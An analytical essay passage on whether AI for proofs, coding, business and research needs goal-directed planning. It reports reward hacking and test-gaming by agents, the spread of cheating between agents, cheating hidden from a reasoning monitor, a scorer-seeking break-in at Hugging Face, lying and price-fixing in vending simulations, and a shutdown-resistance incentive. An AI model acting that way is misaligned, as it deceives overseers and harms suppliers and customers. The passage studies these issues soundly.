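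Yudkowsky's phrase covers more than text, since a company can also test whether a factory makes more paperclips. The methods may well work for factories too, but the score would then depend on the system's effects on the world. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that the results would be equally safe.

### Tools and subproblems

In *Superintelligence*, as Williams recounts, Bostrom imagines an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to help. A model that can only write a single answer of limited length can't do anything like this. A system with tools can also run commands, and it chooses each one to improve its chances of finding a proof, so it is goal-directed even if only the proof is scored.

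In the August attempt, Claude's commands were useful and apparently harmless. It ran calculations and downloaded 54 papers to check that its result was new. But a proof checker gives a proof the same score regardless of how the system found it. If using someone else's computers without permission made success more likely, a reward for valid proofs alone would favour that, so people have to set separate limits on how the system finds proofs.

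A system with tools for editing files might also alter the statement to be proved or exploit a bug in the checker, much as some coding agents have tampered with their tests. Buzzard ran Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an exported copy that malicious code in the original files couldn't affect.

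Choosing subproblems is difficult to reward because a checker can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that it helps. Rewarding every true result would encourage the system to prove endless trivial ones, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5. The system therefore needs to estimate how much each result would contribute to the final proof, as AlphaGo's value network estimated who would win from a given position. This involves planning, but towards a proof that a person has asked for. If the system also chose which theorems to work on, its objective would have to include how much they matter, which depends partly on what mathematicians find interesting or useful.

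## Software engineering: fixed pipelines compared with agents

Tests check software much as a proof checker checks a proof, but less completely, because a program that passes its tests may still fail in cases nobody thought to test. Even so, tests have helped developers automate a lot of programming. A model can complete code as a person types, work inside a fixed pipeline that locates and repairs a fault, or act as an agent that decides its own next step.

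### One bug, three methods

Suppose a booking website emails customers reminders of their appointments. A customer in New York complains that the reminder for a 9 p.m. appointment gave the next day's date. The site stores times in Coordinated Universal Time, four or five hours ahead of New York, and one function reads the date before converting to local time.

With code completion, a programmer finds the function with the bug, deletes the faulty line and starts typing a new one. The model predicts the rest of the line from the surrounding code, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or ignores it. The model needs no objective, because the programmer has diagnosed the problem and will check the result.

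A fixed pipeline starts from the complaint and the site's code. It prompts a model to identify which files look relevant, then to choose which lines to change, and then to write several possible *patches* (changes to the code). Finally, it runs tests and picks a patch. The designers chose these steps in advance, and the pipeline follows the same ones for every bug.

An agent might start by booking a 9 p.m. appointment to reproduce the problem. The web page shows the right date but the email shows the wrong one, so the agent opens the email code and corrects the function. It then runs the tests, and a calendar test fails because the calendar uses the same function and had been compensating for the error. The agent corrects the calendar too. It could not have planned this step at the start, because the complaint didn't mention a calendar.

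### Agentless

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether repairing software needs agents. They used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems focused on bugs. It is drawn from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests for Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A system receives the report or request and the project's code, and has to change the code to resolve the problem.

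Their pipeline used OpenAI's GPT-4o in a fixed order:

1. Locate the fault. The model picks suspicious files from a list of file names, and a text search adds others. For the top three files, the model sees only the headings of functions and classes and picks the relevant ones. It then reads those in full and picks the places to edit. It repeats this last choice to get four sets of places.
2. Write ten patches for each set, or 40 in total.
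3. Write up to 40 tests that should reproduce the bug. The pipeline runs them on the original code, discards any that don't show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest.
4. Keep the patches that break the fewest existing tests, then those that pass the new test. Of these, submit the patch that occurs most often, ignoring differences such as spacing and comments.

Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems, more than any open-source agent at the time.

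| System | Model | Solved | Cost per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeStory Aide (closed agent) | not listed | 43.0% | not published |
| MentatBot (closed agent) | GPT-4o | 38.0% | not published |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| OpenDevin (open agent) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 |
| Moatless (open agent) | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent (open agent) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |
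| Search for files, then write one patch | Claude 3 Opus | 4.3% | $0.25 |

This was good evidence that bug repair did not need an agent in 2024. It was weaker evidence that agents had no advantage, because MentatBot did better with the same model, and Moatless cost much less, though it solved fewer problems. Companies had not published enough about their closed agents for anyone to check how they worked.

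Xia and colleagues attributed the agents' results partly to the models of the time. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on a problem, often misused its tools, and was bad at ignoring misleading information, so one wrong step could ruin all the later ones. These weaknesses come from the models rather than from the task of repairing bugs, so better models would probably help agents more than pipelines.

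Besides generating code, Agentless tested 40 patches and used the results to choose between them. This is optimisation at run time, with an objective that scores the patch. The score in the last row of the table, where a model wrote a patch without testing it, is much lower, although the older model accounts for some of the gap. As in mathematics, repeated attempts help more when a verifier can check them, but Agentless had a poor verifier. It produced tests that appeared to reproduce the bug for 213 problems, but only 94 of those tests accepted the correct fix.

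### Where agents have the advantage

Some SWE-bench problems were flawed. Xia and colleagues found that 4.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite included the exact fix in their descriptions, 10% lacked essential information and 5% suggested a misleading solution. They made a cleaner version, and OpenAI released another, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI at first used Agentless to show what GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 could do on real code. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the best SWE-bench score was about 75%, according to a comment on a post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*.

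High scores did not always mean usable code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke conventions. Attention has since moved to longer and more varied tasks, which suit agents better than fixing a single bug does.

One reason is that nobody knows in advance how many steps such a task will take. A pipeline designed to fix one function has no step for repairing a calendar that the fix breaks. Another is that a system can get some information only by acting. The booking site's code may not show how the database stores times, so someone has to run a query to find out. Designers can add a query to the pipeline, but only if they foresee that it will be useful.

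Agents can also correct errors as they work. Suppose each step of a task has a 5% chance of error, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. A system that never corrects errors will complete a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time. If it detects and fixes four out of five errors, those rates rise to 82% and 37%. On long tasks, generating 40 complete attempts, as Agentless does, helps less than correcting errors. If each attempt at the 100-step task has a 0.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 40 succeeds is only 21%.

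These advantages come from the closed loop. A model could in principle learn to work this way by imitating records of programmers at work, including their mistakes and corrections. But finished code rarely shows how someone recovered from a wrong turn. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise correcting its own mistakes, and tests provide a reward that is easy to compute.

There is some evidence that this training matters. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such settings, though it has too little earlier data to be confident.

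### How long a task models can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains that researchers record how long skilled people take to do each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as that time increases. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. If a model completes most ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and few day-long ones, its horizon is two hours, though the model may take much more or much less than two hours to do a two-hour task.

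The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

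A 50% chance of success is too low for many purposes. For GPT-5, tdo gives a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. If the model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute's worth of work, the 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, so GPT-5 evidently also failed some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind METR's original figures took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take.

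The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make even the doubling time wrong.

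Tasks with checkable answers may also flatter the models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though: METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

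Agents can now do long programming tasks that pipelines like Agentless were not designed for. But METR's trend in task length combines better models, more training and better tools, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether completing long tasks requires a system to pursue objectives.

### Moving half a million lines of code

Much longer projects are possible when people organise the work. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. The translation took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic,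 which owns Bun and makes Claude.

Sumner made the main decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the old structure, so that his team would still recognise the code. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, checked the resulting guide, and tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The work then ran in about 50 loops, with up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. In a typical loop, one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This combines the two designs, since Sumner fixed the order of the stages, as in a pipeline, and agents worked within each stage.

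He spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and having Claude change the instructions for the loops. Within two minutes of the full start, copies of Claude were disrupting each other's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes, so he banned those commands. Later, he asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile (translate into a form the computer can run). When a function had errors, Claude replaced it with an empty placeholder, which would compile. A new rule for the reviewers ended this within a few hours.

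The task suited agents unusually well. The old program defined the correct behaviour, and its tests, which made more than a million checks, worked equally well on the new one. Sumner merged the new code only after confirming that the tests were really running and that all of them passed. The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which his team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

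### Why rewarding finished work rewards cheating

The empty placeholders matched the wording of Sumner's request but didn't give him what he wanted. In training, a similar gap can lead to reward hacking.

Suppose a coding task has a mistake in one of its tests, so no correct program can pass. A model makes eight attempts. Seven are honest and fail, while one recognises the test's input and returns the answer that the test expects. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training method, which compares the attempts in a group, gives the cheating attempt a value of +2.65 and each honest one −0.38. An attempt that correctly reported the faulty test would also get −0.38.

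On an easier task with sound tests, five honest attempts and one cheat might pass, and all six would get +0.58. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks where honest attempts rarely succeed, and developers need such hard tasks to improve a strong model.

Developers can penalise the cheating they detect, but this may teach a model to hide it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and training penalised signs of cheating. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The paper also cites studies in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks also cheated on unrelated ones.

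In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. In Greenblatt's summary, the agents already had a way to cheat and spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

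### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid studied a milder form of cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong. Their instructions told them not to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. To follow these instructions, an agent had to report the problem or hand in a correct program that the faulty test would reject. Each agent could list, read and write files, run the tests and submit its work.

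In many of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These are some of the results for that model:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
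| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another experiment, adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

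Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Across these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The habit carried over to new problems only in some conditions. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

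Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already labelled as accepted in the record.

### The objective, the freedom to act and the scoring

Scoring had a large effect on how often the model cheated in these experiments. The faulty test made cheating the only way to pass, and the model cheated far more when the instructions said that passing code would be accepted. Its weights were the same in every condition, so differences in training can't explain the increase.

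But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated under the same scoring, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Its training may have given it different priorities. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Cheating doesn't require much freedom to act. Two small open models that wrote a single reply, instead of working in a loop, also cheated more after seeing a cheat accepted. A pipeline like Agentless could submit a cheat too, if one of its 40 patches hard-coded the expected answers and passed the tests. Freedom has more effect on how much harm cheating can do. A model that only completes lines of code can write a bad line, but it can't break into another company's computers.

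Some of the copying may have been imitation rather than pursuit of an objective. Language models readily continue patterns in their input, and a teammate's cheat is an example of code that passes. When Vaid showed lone agents a cheat with no label or author, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. An accepted cheat in the record had a much larger effect, so imitation probably explains only part of the result.

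The cause of the Hugging Face incident is harder to establish, because nobody has published a comparable experiment that changes one factor at a time. The agents were trying to raise a score and had enough freedom to look for the scorer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs.

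Vaid recommends that systems label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Hidden tests used in training would also stop a model from earning reward by writing code that passes only the visible tests. They offer less protection against an agent that can search for them or tamper with the program that runs them, so developers who give agents more freedom also have to secure the scoring system.

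## Running a business: one planner or many narrow systems

A programming task ends when the code works, but running a business is ongoing. A firm might ask a language model for a plan to reduce its delivery costs, and a manager can judge the plan by reading it. But to keep the firm profitable for a year, someone has to carry out the plan, notice when a supplier raises its prices and adjust the plan before the money runs out. Profit also depends on how customers, suppliers and competitors react to the firm's decisions, often months later.

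### Single pieces of work

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, tests the first kind of task. Models produce documents, spreadsheets and slides like those that people in 44 occupations make at work. Professionals then compare each result with a person's, without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model matched or beat the person in about 71% of comparisons.

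The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of more than 25 hours each. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the main score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

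The best score on the index rose from 2.5% at its launch in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes the higher score to Claude Fable 5 and places Claude Opus 4.8 second with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 third with 6.3%. Newer models would probably do better.

At the end of 2025, models did well on GDPval and very badly on the Remote Labor Index. The length of the Remote Labor Index projects may explain part of the gap, but many of them also require 3D models, video or audio, which language models handle less well than documents. The gap is therefore weak evidence that longer work needs a planner.

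Neither benchmark covers the decisions a business owner has to make. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over whole professions. For example, the owner of an animation studio has to find clients, while a freelance task starts with a client who already knows they want an animation.

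### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation built by the testing company Andon Labs, comes closer to running a business. Each model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, which it runs for a simulated year. The model searches the internet for suppliers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model goes out of business if it fails to pay this for more than ten days in a row.

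The simulation also includes problems that would make a fixed plan fail. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. Others deliver late or close down, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model receives instructions that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average balance of $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's Chinese-language report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times as much as Gemini. These scores exclude the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts at $810 a year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, which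 earned $14,428. Subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

The best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Both depend on adjusting actions in response to their results. But the leaderboard only compares language models with each other, so it doesn't show how well a simple program could do by reordering whatever sells and adding a fixed margin.

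### Real shops

Models have done worse with real customers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It pursued profit too weakly and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and letting customers talk it into discounts. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

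Adding a second agent doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment at a newspaper's offices, one agent ran a large kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000 and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Newer models have had a harder test. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models had to think of their own business ideas and compete for profit in the real world. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports how three models did with five businesses each, $1,000 per business and no human help:

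| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra did best by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 made $698 in sales, mostly of building-permit reports and funeral programmes, but spent more than that to get them.

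The 77-hour horizon probably affected the ranking. Advertising costs money immediately but may bring in customers for months, so it looks like a waste over such a short period. Few human founders would have made a profit by then either. The test does show that an objective and freedom to act aren't enough, because a business also needs good judgement about what people will buy.

### What the models did for money

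Andon Labs reports a lot of misconduct in the simulations. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had agreed with its supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts, such as $0.95 for a can of cola instead of about $1.20. In another run, a new supplier matched a fake quote.

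The table gives the average balance of five models when each ran a machine alone. The conduct comes from these runs and from a competitive version in which several models ran machines at the same location.

| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented bids, joined price cartels, ignored complaints |
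| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing |

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke agreements with rival agents. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose supplies it controlled, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs in other business simulations.

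This behaviour is unsurprising given the objective. A false quote that wins a discount raises the bank balance and a refund lowers it, while the supplier's loss and the customer's annoyance count only if they affect later sales. But the objective doesn't make misconduct inevitable. GPT-6 Astra had the same objective and earned more than any other model in the table without lying.

The results also don't settle whether honesty reduces earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. The results for Astra and Opus 4.8 conflict. Models also differ in how well they negotiate and track stock, so a fair test would run the same model with and without a rule against lying.

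Some models may also behave differently because they know they are in a simulation. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the benchmark from the paper about it and suspected that the traders it dealt with were fake. It came 12th with $9,628, and Andon Labs attributes only part of this poor result to the model's unwillingness to take risks. A model that lies to a supplier it believes to be imaginary might not lie to a real one. In the real businesses, Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth on a form. But misconduct isn't confined to simulations, because Gemini 4 Neon entered a false date of birth twice in the real businesses and promised customers things it didn't yet have.

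### Carlsmith's three reasons to expect planners

These systems all plan, but that might only reflect what developers chose to test. Carlsmith asks whether developers have strong incentives to build AI systems that plan in pursuit of objectives and have what he calls *strategic awareness*. A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world is good enough for it to work out what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. Fable 5's scheme to control a competitor's supplies seems to involve at least a little strategic awareness.

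He gives three reasons to expect such systems:

1. They are useful. Creating and selling a product means acting in a complex, unfamiliar environment with few chances for trial and error. A system that can predict what its actions will lead to, and choose between them on that basis, has a general way of coping. Strategic awareness helps it deal with other people and recognise the routes open to it.
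2. Available methods may favour them, because one general planner may be cheaper to build than many specialised systems. Developers also train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which makes it hard to keep them ignorant of their own situation.
3. They may arise as a by-product of training for something else, such as predicting text, and developers might not be able to tell. Separate systems could also interact in ways that amount to planning, even if nobody designed them to.

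Because Carlsmith relies mostly on the first reason, he would be substantially reassured if planners turned out to have no special advantage. He also lists reasons to doubt that planners will dominate. Many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need planning at current levels of performance. Specialised systems may need less planning, just as specialised factory workers do. And if planners are dangerous, buyers have a reason to prefer something else.

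Carlsmith's warning about the poor record of claims that a task needs human abilities also applies to business. People run companies by making plans based on a broad picture of the world, but evolution shaped human minds under constraints that don't apply to AI. When Carlsmith wrote in 2021, it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though both tasks might have seemed to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars managed with little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though driving had seemed to require it.

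The business results since then support the first reason only in part. General language models in a closed loop can run a simulated shop for a year, which no 2021 model could have done, but the results don't show that a different design would fail. The second reason fits the evidence better, because Andon Labs gave general models a page of instructions and some tools, and didn't need to train a special vending model.

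### Many bounded services

In a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different design, which he called comprehensive AI services. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking another service's design. Together, the services could cover every task that people want done, including developing new services. No single system would need to pursue its own goals across all these tasks.

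Carlsmith thinks many of Drexler's arguments apply mainly to agents that improve themselves or pursue unlimited goals. A planner that runs one company for a year does neither, so it could still be worth building even if Drexler is right about those agents. But Carlsmith takes seriously the idea of dividing the work among several systems, and applies it to a chief executive's long-term planning. One system generates plans, a second predicts each plan's effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems.

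Suppose the generator proposes three plans for a drinks company:

| Plan | Predicted extra earnings | Predicted chance that the judges approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise prices by 3% | $2 million | 99% |
| Open a second warehouse | $3 million | 97% |
| Secretly agree prices with a competitor | $5 million | 2% |

A short piece of code discards every plan with less than a 95% chance of approval and picks the most profitable remaining plan, the warehouse. The task divider then assigns the lease, hiring and transport to other systems.

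The earnings forecaster outputs a number without trying to get any plan chosen. The legality predictor forecasts a verdict, and the task divider would split up a loss-making plan as readily as a profitable one. The system selects for profit because the generator searches for plans that the forecaster rates highly, and a line of code compares their forecast earnings. The company therefore does whatever is expected to earn the most within the rules, so the whole is goal-directed even though no part is trying to make the company money. Carlsmith stresses that this is by design, since the designers built the system to plan.

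### What the division gains and costs

Dividing the job makes the objective easier to find and change. Without retraining anything, the owners can raise the threshold for approval to 99%, which would rule out the warehouse. They can test the legality predictor on past plans and verdicts. They can also replace it with the judges, and Carlsmith thinks such human steps could be a useful check. He adds that a human step helps only if it constrains what the system does, and that people will slow the system down more as its other parts get faster.

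The division also gives the forecaster no direct incentive to mislead anyone, because its training rewards only accuracy. This is less certain if developers keep the forecasters that are most accurate over several years. A forecaster could then improve its record by giving high scores to plans with predictable results, much as some learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments made their users more predictable.

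A bigger problem is that the generator searches for plans that pass the checks. Suppose the legality predictor wrongly approves one illegal plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If the generator proposes ten illegal plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. If it proposes 10,000, about ten get through on average, and the chance that none does is less than one in 20,000. Since breaking the law can be profitable, the most profitable approved plan may well be an illegal one. A better generator therefore needs a better predictor, or a person who checks the final choice.

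The check also has to cover the individual messages that carry out a plan. "Negotiate with a new supplier" is a legal plan, but the lies on Vending-Bench were in the emails that carried it out. Spending one minute on each of the 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run would take a person 50 to 100 hours. At $30 an hour, this would cost $1,500 to $3,000, less than a fifth of the top model's final balance. Checking everything might therefore be affordable even for a vending machine business, but the reviewer would have to know what the last supplier really charged to notice a false quote.

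Another drawback of fixed divisions of labour, shared by pipelines for repairing software, is that they handle only what their designers foresaw. If the new warehouse floods, someone has to send the problem back to the plan generator with the right information. Designers can automate this by running the whole cycle again every day. The system then copes better with surprises, and it also pursues profit more persistently.

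Dividing the work also does not limit how capable the whole system can become. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to AI that outperforms whole human organisations. The safety of a divided system therefore depends on keeping the checks effective, and having many parts adds little safety by itself. Splitting the work among copies of one general model, as in the newspaper kiosk, may add the least, because the copies are likely to share weaknesses.

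### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system's ability to do long tasks and its tendency to act as if it wants things are nearly the same thing. In his usage, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program wants to win in this sense because it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays.

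He argues that a long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody can list in advance. A system that drifts towards a different target after each obstacle will rarely reach the original target. So a system that reliably succeeds must keep finding its way back to that target, which is what "wanting" means here. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It makes a similar point when it discusses METR's measurements, arguing that longer tasks require more initiative.

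Soares also claims, with less supporting argument, that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people came to want food, warmth and admiration, and then invented birth control. A system that has the wrong target and is good at overcoming obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

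The first claim describes Vending-Bench well. When a supplier closes, a successful model finds another and keeps making money. But the claim is nearly true by definition, as Soares more or less admits, and we can infer little from it about what the model would do outside the task. Critics reply that a system can steer toward a result within a task without having aims that last beyond it. On this view, most of the agency comes from the instructions and from the code that makes the model plan, act and review its work. Similarly, a calculator built into a trading program doesn't acquire the program's goal.

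Under Carlsmith's definition, a system can count as a planner even if it has objectives only while it has a task. Current use also fits the critics' view, since the same general models run shops, write code and prove theorems, depending on what they are asked. If running a shop required a lasting desire for profit, these models should show that desire in other tasks too, for example by trying to earn money while fixing a bug.

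However, a goal that ends with the task can still cause trouble during it. Suppose a model has $6,000 on day 200 and forecasts a balance of $15,000 at the end of the year. If the owner switches it off, it will finish $9,000 short of that forecast, so its objective gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if the objective covers nothing after day 365. A model could also lie to suppliers without having a lasting goal. The critics' objection therefore counts more against Soares's larger conclusion, that systems good at long tasks will have persistent goals of their own, than against his worry about what they might do during a task.

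The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because there is no agreed measure of how tool-like a system is. A useful experiment would have the same model run the same shop with a different objective, such as keeping customers satisfied while breaking even, and change the objective halfway through the year. The result would support the critics if the model switched completely, and Soares if it kept inventing quotes to save money it no longer needed.

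## Scientific research: the proposal for an AI that predicts without goals

An AI system might produce much of the knowledge that research aims at just by predicting accurately, whereas running a shop requires something in the business to pursue profit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit called LawZero to build a predictive system of this kind, which he calls Scientist AI. Most other developers are automating research with agents.

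### Which steps need an objective

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a compound slows a disease. Its work has five steps:

1. Explain the existing data. A predictive model can estimate how probable each explanation is, given past measurements.
2. Propose hypotheses, such as that the compound blocks a certain enzyme. A generative model can do this.
3. Choose experiments. This means comparing possible tests and picking the best, so it needs an objective.
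4. Run the experiments. A person or a robot has to act, but can follow a fixed protocol without any aim concerning the disease.
5. Decide what matters. Whether this disease deserves the money more than another depends on what people value.

The choice of experiments matters most when they are expensive. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a system can generate huge numbers of candidates because checking them costs almost nothing. Biomedical tests are slow and costly, and each provides only part of the information researchers want. Zitnik suggests that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses against new results. If an experiment takes a month, having a scientist spend a day choosing it adds little delay.

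### Learning from chosen data

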